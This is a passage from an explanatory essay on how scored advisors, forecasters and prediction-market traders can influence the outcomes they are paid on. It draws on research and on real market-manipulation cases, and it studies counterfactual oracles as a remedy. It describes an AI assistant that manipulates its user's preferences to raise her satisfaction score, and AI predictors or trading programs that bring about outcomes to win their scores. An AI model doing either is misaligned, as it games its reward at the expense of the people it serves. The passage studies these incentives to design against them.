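On the left, γ is how much more an agent earns from honest advice than from dishonest advice when the verdict is fully independent. D is the agent's outside interest in the decision, such as a commission. L is how much the payment can vary with the verdict, and ε, the *leakage*, is how far the agent's own report can shift the probability of any verdict. Half of the last term accounts for the agent changing its own verdict, and the other half for the agent telling a biased evaluator what that evaluator tends to reward.

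As a made-up example, suppose the payment can vary by up to $10,000 and the report can shift the verdict by up to 5 percentage points. This leakage can reduce the financial advantage of honest advice over dishonest advice by up to $1,000. If that advantage would otherwise be $1,500 and the commission is $400, the condition holds with $100 to spare. If leakage rises to 8 percentage points, the possible reduction rises to $1,600 and the guarantee fails, even without a commission.

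Raising all the payments would outweigh the commission, which stays at $400, but not the leakage, because larger payments also increase the reward for influencing the verdict. The only remedies for leakage are a more independent verdict or a scheme that pays more for honesty relative to the payment at stake.

These mathematical results show how much leakage an operator can tolerate, not how much occurs in practice. There is some reason to expect leakage even when the advisor and the evaluator are separate programs. Della Penna cites a 2024 experiment in which language models acting as judges favoured text they recognised as their own. An assistant and an evaluator built on the same model could therefore share an unintended bias.

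### Influence that helps the client

An honest advisor in the factory example also has great influence. The advice raises the machine's chance of running from 5 to 60 percent if the manager would otherwise have picked B. A doctor who recommends an effective treatment and a teacher who assigns the right exercises have the same kind of influence.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views of such effects. One is that the people who build a predictive model should use its influence to bring about good outcomes, and the other is that they should estimate the influence and correct for it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because the first lets the modellers' values shape the predictions, which can make them less credible, and the second can lose real benefits.

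A tutoring program might be scored on how many pupils pass a test on Friday. It could raise the pass rate from 40 to 70 percent by recommending exercises that teach fractions, or by finding out which questions are coming and drilling pupils on those. Friday's score would be the same either way. A second test with different questions could show which method the program had used, as long as the program's score did not depend on that test. If it did, the scoring would also reward drilling pupils for the second test. The same check works for the repair, where someone can see whether the machine still runs the next month, and for medical treatment, where a doctor who doesn't know what the advisor recommended can examine the patient.

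A separate measurement works less well when the advice changes what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. A survey a year later would show that she was satisfied, though at the start she might have found this outcome horrifying.

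Considering only the earlier self's judgment doesn't settle the matter either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. He would approve of this influence beforehand, but after becoming a poet he would come to hate the life he had wanted and would no longer approve of the influence.

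Carroll and colleagues show that one may not be able to tell from the mathematics of such a case whether the influence is good. The same numbers can describe a user becoming a conspiracy theorist or, with a different story around them, a change that most people would welcome. The researchers compared eight possible standards for an assistant whose user's preferences can change. Every standard either rewarded some influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the assistant could do nothing in many situations.

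## Forecasters and traders who can act on the outcome

A published forecast can change an outcome only if someone reads it and reacts in time. A baseball pitcher who has bet on his next pitch can throw the pitch that wins the bet without anyone else reacting. A short scoring window does much less to prevent this influence by action, because the person who controls the outcome can usually also choose when to act.

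### How markets and platforms pay

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) describes the rules of the Iowa Electronic Markets. For $1, a trader can buy a pair of shares, a "yes" share that pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share that pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders then buy and sell the two kinds separately. If a "yes" share costs 20 cents, people usually read the price as a 20 percent chance that the event will happen. *Settlement*, which forecasting platforms call resolution, is the procedure that establishes whether the event happened and pays the holders.

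Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask users for probabilities and give them points. Some also compare each user with the crowd, so beating other forecasters matters as well as being right.

*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) describes a *market scoring rule*, in which traders take turns changing a single published probability. Each trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who raises the probability from p to almost 100 percent receives about b × ln(1/p) dollars if the event happens. The operator chooses b to set the size of the stakes.

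### When acting pays

Suppose "yes" shares in a contract on whether an app will launch by Friday cost 20 cents, and the launch has a 20 percent chance. The project manager could raise the chance to 70 percent by giving up her free time this week, which she values at $600. This would add 50 cents to the expected value of each share she owns, so she comes out ahead if she owns more than 1,200 shares. With 3,000 shares, she spends $600 on the shares and $600 worth of time, and receives $2,100 on average, for a profit of $900. Without the extra work, she would break even on the same shares on average.

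In general, acting pays when

n × Δ > c,

where n is the number of shares, Δ is how much the act changes the probability, and c is the cost of acting. The cost includes any expected punishment. A 10 percent risk of a $5,000 fine adds $500, which would cut the manager's profit to $400 but wouldn't change her decision.

She could also buy "no" shares at 80 cents and make sure the launch fails. Each share would gain only 20 cents, but missing a deadline might cost her almost nothing.

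A participant who can make an event certain gains much more if the event seemed unlikely. The table assumes that the price stays the same while the participant buys. The last column gives the participant's lead in score over a crowd whose forecast equals the price, measured on the quadratic scale used earlier.

| Price of a "yes" share | Shares for $1,000 | Profit per share | Total profit | Lead over the crowd, in points |
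|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 20,000 | 95 cents | $19,000 | 1.805 |
| 50 cents | 2,000 | 50 cents | $1,000 | 0.500 |
| 95 cents | 1,053 | 5 cents | $53 | 0.005 |

A participant who can bring about an unlikely event can in effect bet on it at long odds. However, unlikely events are often harder to cause, and buying 20,000 shares would normally raise the price. Small markets also limit the temptation by limiting the winnings. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule with b set at $1,000, the most anyone could win by making the event certain is about $3,000 if the probability starts at 5 percent, $690 at 50 percent and $50 at 95 percent.

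An accuracy score that involves no comparison to the crowd gives no extra reward for surprises. An honest forecast of 20 percent for the app has an expected score of 0.68. A forecaster who could guarantee either result would score 1 by predicting it and causing it, so they would do best to choose whichever result is easier to cause. The same applies to a myopic AI predictor that can send messages or place orders, because the gain is in the current question's score.

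Shortening the window to ten minutes rules out acts that are too slow to finish in time, such as saving the launch, but the manager may well still be able to spoil it.

### Why a small trader gains little from the forecast itself

A trader who can't act on the event might still try to influence it through the market's published forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a trader with little weight in the market has little incentive to do this. In their model, each participant submits one probability, and the market publishes the average, weighted by share of the capital. A proper scoring rule then rewards each participant for their own probability.

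If w is a participant's weight, α the sensitivity of the event to the published average, and q the true chance after publication, the best submission p under the quadratic score satisfies

p − q = wα(p − 1/2).

This is the formula for a single predictor with the sensitivity multiplied by w. In the crowdfunding example, a lone predictor gained 0.012 points by exaggerating an 80 percent chance to 90 percent. With a hundred equal participants, everyone submits about 80.1 percent, and the true chance is almost exactly 80 percent. If the other 99 are honest, the last one can gain less than a millionth of a point by exaggerating, because the gain depends on the square of the participant's weight.

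When one trader is large, the market's forecast can be less accurate than those of its small traders. Suppose one trader has half the weight in the crowdfunding market and many tiny traders share the rest. The large trader submits 83.8 percent and the tiny traders submit the true chance, 80.4 percent, so the market's published average is 82.1 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that readers might then prefer the small traders' forecasts. But if everyone followed those instead, the published average would no longer influence the event.

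The result assumes that everyone knows how the event responds to the forecast, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that a stable set of submissions always exists. The result also covers only influence by report. A trader too small to affect the published forecast may still profit from acting on the event, because the condition n × Δ > c doesn't depend on the weight w.

### Traders who work against one another

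Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled what happens when many traders can affect the outcome. A company opens a market on whether a project will finish on time, and the employees who trade in it also work on the project. Each can raise or lower the odds of success, but larger shifts take disproportionately more effort. Employees who are more optimistic than the market bet on success and work towards it, while pessimists bet on failure and work against it. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

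The efforts usually don't cancel completely. For two equally cautious traders, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the net effect moves the project's chance towards 50 percent, though not past it, because the same proportional change in the odds changes a middling probability more than an extreme one. For example, a change that raises a 50 percent chance to 62 percent raises a 90 percent chance only to 94. If the optimist ends up believing the chance is 40 percent and the pessimist 10 percent, the market price is about 21 cents, and the optimist has more to gain from another hour of effort.

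An accuracy score rewards a lone predictor for making the outcome more certain. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure how much manipulation occurs in real companies and left that to later work.

People who control an outcome may also cooperate. *Trading on a Rigged Game* models a market in which the people who decide the outcome may also trade. Suppose Alice and Bob both vote on the outcome and Alice trades first. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice predicts his vote, and the price reflects the outcome she expects. If he is likely to trade, she chooses a price that lets them collude and split the profit, which makes the price a poor guide for outsiders.

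In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) ask how an organiser can pay for predictions without giving anyone a reason to cause harm. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's market on a product launch, which might encourage sabotage. They describe every proper scoring rule that avoids this problem. They also prove that, with n participants, avoiding it may require the organiser to pay on the order of n times as much in the worst case.

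Under the quadratic score, a 2-point bonus for a successful launch, like the bonus in the factory example, ensures that no forecast earns more from failure than from success. But any participant might be the saboteur, so everyone needs the bonus, and fifty forecasters could require 100 extra points. Under an ordinary market scoring rule, each trader is paid for the change from the previous trader's probability, so the total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade.

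### Pushing the price instead of the event

Some manipulators are willing to lose money to move the price. Huang and Shoham imagine a market on how many citations a scientific paper will receive. The paper's author, who is about to be considered for tenure, would overpay for "yes" shares if a high price impressed the committee. These trades don't directly change the number of citations.

How well manipulation works depends on what other traders suspect. In Huang and Shoham's model with one manipulator and one honest trader, the honest trader ignores the manipulator's trade if they know its purpose. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator does best by imitating someone with extremely good news. If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator varies the size of the lie, because always claiming the best possible news would be too suspicious.

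They also tested a cap on how far each trade could move the probability. In simulations, honest traders usually finished revealing what they knew before the manipulator finished pushing the price up. Stopping the market then often gave a better forecast than letting it continue.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator with a target price to a standard model of a financial market. When other traders are unsure of the target, its average value has no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty about it can make prices more accurate on average. Hanson explains in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, that a manipulator's trades carry no information about the event, so people who have some can profit by trading against them. That profit draws more such people into the market.

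Suppose a contract is worth 40 cents and a manipulator pushes its price to 60. An informed trader can sell at 60 cents and expect to make 20 cents on each contract. That expected profit gives people a reason to study the question. Dai and colleagues cite laboratory markets in which other traders discounted biased orders, and real attempts at manipulation whose effects on prices soon disappeared.

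Huang and Shoham raise two reservations. Traders in the model know the average target and how widely it varies, which makes the target easier to correct for. The price can also be accurate on average but badly distorted on a particular day.

Much of the real-world evidence comes from markets that limited how much one person could bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American site PredictIt had a limit of $3,500 per market in 2025, while newer platforms allow positions in the millions. In the paper's simulations, a rich, biased trader could shift the price for a time, in proportion to that trader's share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or copied the price. A temporary distortion matters if people act on the price during a short window.

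Hanson and Oprea's argument doesn't apply to someone who can change the event. A person who buys at 40 cents and then makes the event certain earns 60 cents a share, and an informed trader who bet against the buyer loses. The buyer's trades carry accurate information about the buyer's own plans. If other traders noticed the purchases and followed them, the market would become more accurate, but this would not prevent the event.

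A manipulator can also profit without waiting for the event. In the summer of 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's Democratic senator. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a FiveThirtyEight investigation that found no sign the poll was real. On PredictIt, shares in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to a low of 63 and ended the day at 70. Someone who bought at the low and sold at the close would have made 11 percent, more than a year before the election. A statement on the firm's behalf denied that its purpose was to move markets. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running, so the poll may also have slightly changed the senator's chance of re-election.

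### Words on a call and pitches in a game

The easiest outcomes to control are often the words someone says. On October 30, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held its quarterly call with investors. People had bet about $84,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, on which words would be said during the call. At the end, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following one of these markets and recited "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3". Everyone who had bet that these words would not be said lost within seconds.

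Armstrong later said that he acted spontaneously after a colleague posted a link to the market. There is no evidence that he had placed a bet. The episode is therefore a case of influence by report, since he read the market and changed the outcome because of it. But it also shows how small c can be. An executive could have bought a few thousand shares in the unspoken words in the final minute, when they were cheapest, and then said the words for money.

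In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, with taking bribes to rig individual pitches. Bettors can wager on a pitch's speed and on whether it will be a ball or a strike. The pitchers allegedly told associates in advance what they would throw. According to the indictment, bettors won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and about $60,000 on two by Ortiz. Both men pleaded not guilty.

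The result of a pitch is known in seconds, so bets on single pitches have one of the shortest scoring windows in any betting market. They can still be manipulated, because one player can decide the outcome with almost no harm to the team. Fixing a whole game would usually take several players and would be much easier to notice.

The day after prosecutors announced the charges, Major League Baseball said that its authorised betting companies would cap bets on individual pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout. The cap reduces n in the formula. At even odds, bettors who knew the result would need 2,000 winning bets of $200 to make $400,000. A group with many accounts could still place many bets on the same pitch, but the pattern would be easier to notice.

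### Changing the measurement

Traders can change how a contract settles by changing the reading it depends on, without changing the event itself. In April 2026, Polymarket settled its daily contracts on the temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6 and 15, the station recorded sudden jumps of about 4 and 5°C. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of those days was more than double the usual amount. After inspecting the station and its data, the French weather service filed a tampering complaint with the airport police.

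A nearby sensor recorded no such jump. Traders and weather enthusiasts speculated that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer (Michigan Public, 2026). A Polymarket trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. In May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. The evidence for tampering is strong, but nobody has publicly proved who did it or whether they had placed a bet.

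The Paris weather contracts depended on one thermometer, and a person standing next to it could change the reading in minutes. Averaging several stations would make this harder. With five stations, heating one thermometer by 5°C would raise the average by only 1°C.

Sometimes a bet is settled by a news report, which bettors can try to change after the event itself is over. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) explains that more than $14 million had been bet on a Polymarket contract about Iranian strikes, under which intercepted missiles didn't count. Bettors asked Fabian to change the story. One threatened to kill him and wrote that he stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least that much on revenge. Another offered a journalist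 a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change.

This kind of influence can begin after everyone knows what happened. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that shares in the losing side then cost almost nothing. At 2 cents each, $1,000 buys 50,000 shares, which would pay $50,000 if the market were wrongly settled in that side's favor.

Polymarket settles many contracts through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit, and the outcome stands unless someone else challenges it. In a dispute, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the outcome. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April had about $7 million in trading volume. Liu and colleagues report that the system settled it as "yes" although there was no qualifying agreement. This shows that the procedure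 can produce a wrong answer despite public evidence, but it doesn't by itself prove that the voters were trying to profit.

Most disputes probably have more innocent causes. Liu and colleagues found that over half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the permitted time. As a safeguard against corruption, they propose requiring voters to put up enough of their own money that they would lose at least as much from a corrupt vote as they could gain. A second group of reviewers could overturn the vote and confiscate the money. In simulations using past Polymarket data, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99 percent of the markets that the system accepted.

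### Questions that forecasters settle themselves

Metaculus has had *self-resolving questions*, whose resolution depends at least partly on how users predict they will resolve. In a comment on the *Predict-O-Matic Problems* article, a reader familiar with the site reported at least one case of manipulation but gave no details. This is weak evidence, but users could plausibly manipulate such a question through the forecasts they submit.

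Suppose a question resolves to the average of everyone's final forecasts. The outcome's sensitivity to the published average is then 1, so any number the users agree on will be correct. One of a hundred users can move the average by at most one percentage point. But if a third of the users privately agree to forecast 90 percent while the rest forecast 50, the average rises to about 63 percent.

A better-documented attempt took place on Replication Markets, a project that asked people to predict which scientific findings other researchers could reproduce. The replications took a long time, so the organisers also paid early prizes based on an estimate calculated from participants' answers. In the eighth round, they discovered a coordinated attack that made up about a third of the surveys. They said it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though its effect would have been smaller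 than they had feared.

The organisers had introduced the early prizes to avoid the long wait for results, but this replaced an outcome that participants could hardly affect with one they could influence. Any operator who shortens a scoring window by using a quick measurement instead of a slow one takes the same risk.

### Rules for people with control

In the United States, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces this rule. In March 2026, its staff reminded exchanges of the rule in an advisory. They identified contracts as more open to manipulation when one person or a small group could decide the outcome, such as contracts on an injury to a particular player. The agency also asked for public comments on possible new rules for prediction markets.

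Markets on which words someone will say, or on single pitches, are hard to reconcile with that requirement, at least when the stakes are large. But applying the rule takes a lot of judgement, because someone has some control over almost every event that people bet on.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that ordinary securities law doesn't apply to most trades in prediction markets. The CFTC's rules cover registered platforms, but the agency has little experience with people who trade on privileged government information. An official who can decide an event's outcome also knows the decision before anyone else, so the same trade can involve both inside information and control over the outcome.

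Kalshi's own rules prohibit trading by anyone who can influence a contract's outcome. In February 2026, it announced that it had fined a candidate for governor of California about $2,200 and banned him for five years for betting roughly $200 on his own race. In March, it said it would block politicians and athletes in advance from certain markets on their own contests. Polymarket published rules that month against trading by people who can influence an outcome. France's gambling regulator, ANJ, has gone further by treating prediction markets as illegal gambling and moving to block access to Polymarket's website.

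A fine much larger than the bet can make changing the outcome unprofitable, but only if the platform catches people often enough. Kalshi could identify the candidate because it knows its customers' names. It is harder to catch a pitcher whose friend places the bet or an anonymous trader standing beside a thermometer. These bans also don't apply to someone like Armstrong, who apparently changed an outcome without betting on it.

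Such rules work best when only a few identifiable people control the outcome. They are much harder to apply to a contract on the price of a share or Bitcoin, because anyone with enough money can move the price.

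## Price contracts that settle within minutes

In 2026, moving the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds was enough to decide some bets on it. In a study first posted in June 2026, Dai and colleagues used the public record of those bets to compare contracts of different lengths. A revised version in November also covered what happened after the settlement rule changed.

Polymarket launched its five-minute crypto contracts on February 12, 2026 (Polymarket, 2026). In the Bitcoin version, an "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its starting price, and a "down" share pays $1 otherwise. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Fortune (2026) reported that by March, traders had exchanged more than $60 million of these bets in a single day.

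The settlement price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges into one figure. Until August, Polymarket compared a single reading at the start with one at the end. Dai and colleagues found that Bitcoin's price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was typically within about 2.5 basis points of Chainlink's and indicated the official winner about 85 percent of the time.

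### Who pushes and who pays

Some futures contracts end in *cash settlement*, in which the holder receives money based on the asset's price instead of the asset itself. In 1992, before crypto existed, Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi modelled a trader who buys such a contract and then trades the asset to move the settlement price. Later researchers found price distortions around the settlement of contracts on shares and on measures of stock market volatility.

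The model in the Polymarket study applies this to a yes/no bet. A trader with no information about what Bitcoin is worth may buy the "up" contract and then buy Bitcoin just before settlement. She buys Bitcoin only when doing so could change the result. If the price has already risen, the contract will pay anyway, and if the price has fallen a long way, her purchase can't raise it enough.

If a trader often tries to push up the price by buying Bitcoin shortly before a contract settles, dealers come to expect it and raise their prices less in response. She therefore does better by entering only some of the time.

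Ordinary buyers of the contract lose money because of this, even if they never trade with the manipulator. Sometimes Bitcoin dips and then recovers because of genuine late buying. If dealers suspect that this buying is an attempt to push the price up, the price recovers less, and an "up" contract that would have paid may not. In one numerical example, the buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 only 47 percent of the time. Part of the lost money goes to the manipulator, part goes to the market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell the contracts), and the rest covers the cost of pushing the price. Bitcoin's closing price also becomes a less accurate measure of its value.

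Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can make a market more accurate doesn't apply here, because the push changes the event itself.

The model also predicts that pushing works less well over a longer horizon. More ordinary trading usually carries the price further from where it started, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the result. In the example, where 30 percent of ordinary orders come from informed traders, the model gives a 50 percent chance that a push could still decide the result after one round of ordinary trading, 17 percent after nine rounds and about 3 percent after 31. Nobody can convert these rounds into minutes, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

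### The last ten seconds

The researchers compared the two months after the launch with a period in 2025 before Polymarket had these contracts. They looked at *net order flow*, the difference between the value of Bitcoin that traders actively bought and sold. In 2025, the last ten seconds of a five-minute interval were much like the rest. After the launch, typical net order flow in those seconds was about 50 percent higher relative to the rest of the interval, and the price moved about 15 percent more.

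The increase was greatest where a push was most likely to work. In about 6 percent of contracts, an "up" share still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. Relative to earlier trading, late order flow in these near-even contracts was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

Part of the price movement then reversed, as it did after *Mad Money* recommendations but much faster. About a quarter of the last ten seconds' movement disappeared within the next ten seconds in near-even contracts, and about a tenth in the others. No such reversal occurred before the launch. Little more of the movement reversed over the following twenty seconds, so most of it lasted at least that long. Some of the late trades may have reflected news, or other traders may have mistaken a push for a response to news.

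To find out whether the trading changed results, Dai and colleagues selected the tenth of contracts in which late order flow was largest relative to earlier flow in the same contract. They call these 1,613 contracts manipulated, but they identified them only by the size of the late trading, so "contracts with a push" is a more neutral name. Pushes went against the favourite about as often as with it.

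In 304 of these contracts, the market gave one side at least a 90 percent chance and the push went against that side. Over eight weeks, the favourite lost about 104 of them, or 34 percent, compared with 1 percent of contracts without a push. In near-even contracts, a push against the slight favourite raised the other side's winning rate from 41 to 65 percent.

The gap between 34 and 1 percent overstates the effect of manipulation. Heavy selling lowers the price whatever the seller's reason, so contracts with heavy late selling will contain more upsets even without manipulation. A fairer baseline would be equally lopsided trading from before the contract existed. The stronger evidence of manipulation is that the extra trading began when the contract was introduced, was concentrated in bets that were still undecided, and partly reversed afterwards.

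### Did the winners do the pushing?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under a digital wallet address. Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five contracts with a push and made at least $2,000 from such contracts overall. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets met both criteria.

| | Contracts with a push | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
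| 821 wallets classed as manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These sums leave out Polymarket's fees and any money the manipulators lost on Binance, so their net profit was presumably smaller. The total ranges from $4.1 million to $10 million, depending on how strictly a manipulator is defined.

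Luck could produce the pattern in the table, so it doesn't prove that certain people made money only when they manipulated the price. Traders selected for winning a lot in one set of contracts will necessarily show a profit there. If they were just lucky, they should roughly break even elsewhere, as these wallets did. Everyone else will show a combined loss in the selected set, because one trader's gain is another's loss.

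The wallets have not been linked to the accounts that traded on Binance, whose owners are not public. "The pattern looks real to me," Elton Shehdula, head of research at the blockchain data company Allium, told Bloomberg in July, in comments that Allium published. He thought the harder question was whether the traders pushing the price were connected to the wallets collecting the winnings. Some winners may just have been quick to notice a push by someone else. On average, though, the 821 wallets built up their positions throughout the five minutes, which doesn't fit a last-second reaction.

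The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. These purchases could raise the price even if the market maker doesn't intend to change the result.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of a share, so there is little to hedge, yet pushes to Bitcoin's price overturned many such bets. Market makers' exposure also grew steadily over the five minutes, while the Bitcoin trading came in a burst at the end. The late trades were also more than a thousand times larger than the most the market makers could have lost. This last reason is the most convincing because it also rules out market makers who delay hedging until the end. Together, the three reasons make hedging by market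 makers an unlikely explanation for most of the late trading, but they don't rule out news or trading for unrelated reasons.

### A longer contract

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had been trading since October 2025 under the same settlement rule. At its closes, late order flow rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable effect on the size of price movements and no reversal. A lack of money at stake can't explain why traders didn't push the price, since this was the most popular of these contracts before the five-minute version arrived. Because traders may always be busier on the quarter hour, the researchers compared these closes with the same clock times in 2025.

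Late trading was about seven times weaker in the fifteen-minute contract, a larger difference than unrelated price movement alone would suggest. In the earlier example of a 2-basis-point push, tripling the window cut the share of changed results by only about 40 percent, from 7.9 to 4.6 percent. Pushing the price costs money, so a modest drop in the reward could make most pushes unprofitable. The fifteen-minute figures also come from an earlier period, when traders may not yet have discovered the tactic.

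Every fifteen-minute contract ends at the same moment as a five-minute one, so comparing the two over the same months wouldn't separate their effects. After the five-minute contract launched, prices reversed more at these shared closes than at other closes, which suggests that the fifteen-minute contract may have added some incentive of its own. The evidence therefore supports the claim that longer contracts are safer, but it is weaker on how much safer they are.

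### An averaged price

The second change kept the contract at five minutes and altered only how Polymarket measured the price. Bloomberg reported on the study on July 15, and Polymarket announced on July 30 that it would stop using single readings. The five-minute contract settled on a 30-second average from August 7 and a 60-second average from August 14. A push that affects only the last ten of the 60 seconds moves the average a sixth as much as it would move a single reading. Under the earlier assumptions, a 2-basis-point push would change about 1.4 percent of results instead of 7.9 percent.

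Dai and colleagues compared 79 days under the 60-second rule with the 79 days before the switch. The table also includes the first two months of trading. The first two rows show increases over 2025, relative to the rest of the five minutes.

| | Feb 12 – Apr 8, single price | May 20 – Aug 6, single price | Aug 14 – Oct 31, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late net order flow | 50% | 30% | 13% |
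| Increase in late price movement | 15% | 7% | none detectable |
| Late movement reversed within ten seconds, near-even contracts | about 25% | about 20% | none detectable |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost after a push against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost without a push | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Late order flow had already fallen before the switch, from 50 percent above its 2025 level to 30 percent above. But in near-even contracts, where a push matters most, it remained almost as strong as in the first two months. The extra trading there disappeared after the switch.

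The profits almost disappeared too. The same test picked out 921 wallets from the period before the switch, which together had made $7.4 million from contracts with a push. After the switch, 323 of them were still trading, and together they made $8,000 from such contracts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because wallets that had won by luck would have stopped winning even without the new rule.

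The researchers also looked for people who had adapted by pushing the price throughout the averaging period. They applied the same profit test to the tenth of contracts with the largest order flow over the final minute. This identified only 184 wallets, which gained $1.1 million in those contracts and even more in others. The result helps to separate luck from manipulation because it is a rough measure of what selecting winners produces when there is little manipulation. Trading per contract had fallen by over a third, which accounts for some of the drop from $7.4 million, but probably not most of it.

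Upsets were even more common in contracts with heavy trading over the final minute. Favourites at 90 percent or more lost 8.8 percent of the time when that trading went against them, compared with 1.8 percent in other contracts. Dai and colleagues point out that heavy trading also accompanies news. About the same amount of money changed hands in both groups, which favours news as the explanation.

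The switch is the better test of the two design changes because it changed how a single contract was measured without changing its length. But the switch came just after the study received wide publicity, and some manipulators may have stopped because people were watching. Averages for the whole period from May to August can't show whether manipulation had already declined in late July.

Sources also disagree about how much Polymarket changed. The trading newsletter casatrick argued in August that only the closing price had become an average, which would leave the opening price open to manipulation. It added that manipulating the opening price would be a worse bet, because the manipulator would still have to wait out the whole contract. Dai and colleagues report that both prices are now averages. The contract's rules, as copied by Orrery, describe the opening price only as "the price at the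 beginning of that range", but they also specify that the market is about the price in Chainlink's averaged data, which supports Dai and colleagues' account.

Some established exchanges already avoid relying on a single price. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and Nasdaq's yes/no options on its Nasdaq-100 index use the closing auction, which combines many traders' orders. Short contracts are spreading to other assets. Roberts (2026), in *Polymarket launches 15-minute 'Up or Down' contracts for the price of gold*, reported that Polymarket also planned to add contracts on stocks and currencies.

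### A forecaster who publishes but doesn't trade

The study contains no published forecasts, so it gives no direct evidence about whether publishing a forecast can influence the result. But it makes it more plausible that a short burst of trading can change a five-minute result, even in a market as large as Bitcoin's. That is one necessary condition for such influence, and a forecaster would also need readers to do the trading.

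The manipulator in the study can also wait until the last seconds, see whether the result is still in doubt, and do nothing if it isn't. A forecaster who publishes at the start has to influence the price without knowing whether it will matter. Late in the contract, a trader can buy an unlikely outcome for less than ten cents and profit by bringing it about. A forecaster who has already given the favourite a 95 percent chance scores 1.80 points less if it loses than if it wins, so an accuracy score gives the forecaster no reason to want an upset.

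Averaging the price protects much less against a forecaster than against a last-second trader. Suppose a forecast appears at the start of the five minutes, and traders who react within ten seconds raise the price by a lasting 2 basis points. The rise will be in place before the final minute begins, so the average will include all of it. Averaging also smooths out some unrelated price movement, so the forecast would change about 8.2 percent of results, slightly more than the 7.9 percent under a single closing price. Lengthening the contract to fifteen minutes would still help.

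Averaging prices can also make a late forecaster look more skilful. Ten seconds before the end, five sixths of the final minute's prices are already known. As casatrick warns people who test trading programs, accuracy improves towards the close simply because more of the answer is known.

A forecasting program that can place orders could also do everything the study's manipulators are suspected of doing.

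## Ways to remove the incentive to influence

Averaging the settlement price seems to have stopped most last-second pushes on Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, but it would barely reduce the influence of a forecast published at the start. Scoring rules designed to make the reward for influence negligible are impractical. A stop-gradient keeps forecasts accurate but doesn't determine which fixed point they reach. Most other proposals change which forecasts count towards the score or which question the predictor answers.

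### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

A forecast without readers has no influence by report. Armstrong and O'Rourke built their *counterfactual oracle* on this fact. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do, and the oracle gets no reward. In a small fraction of cases, called *erasure events*, the answer stays sealed while an automatic system waits for the outcome and calculates the score. The reward is

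R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The oracle is therefore rewarded only in cases where F does not depend on o, so its best answer is the value it would expect if nobody read the answer. It can't foresee the draw, so it has to treat every question as one that might be scored. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme as supervised learning on a random subset of live questions.

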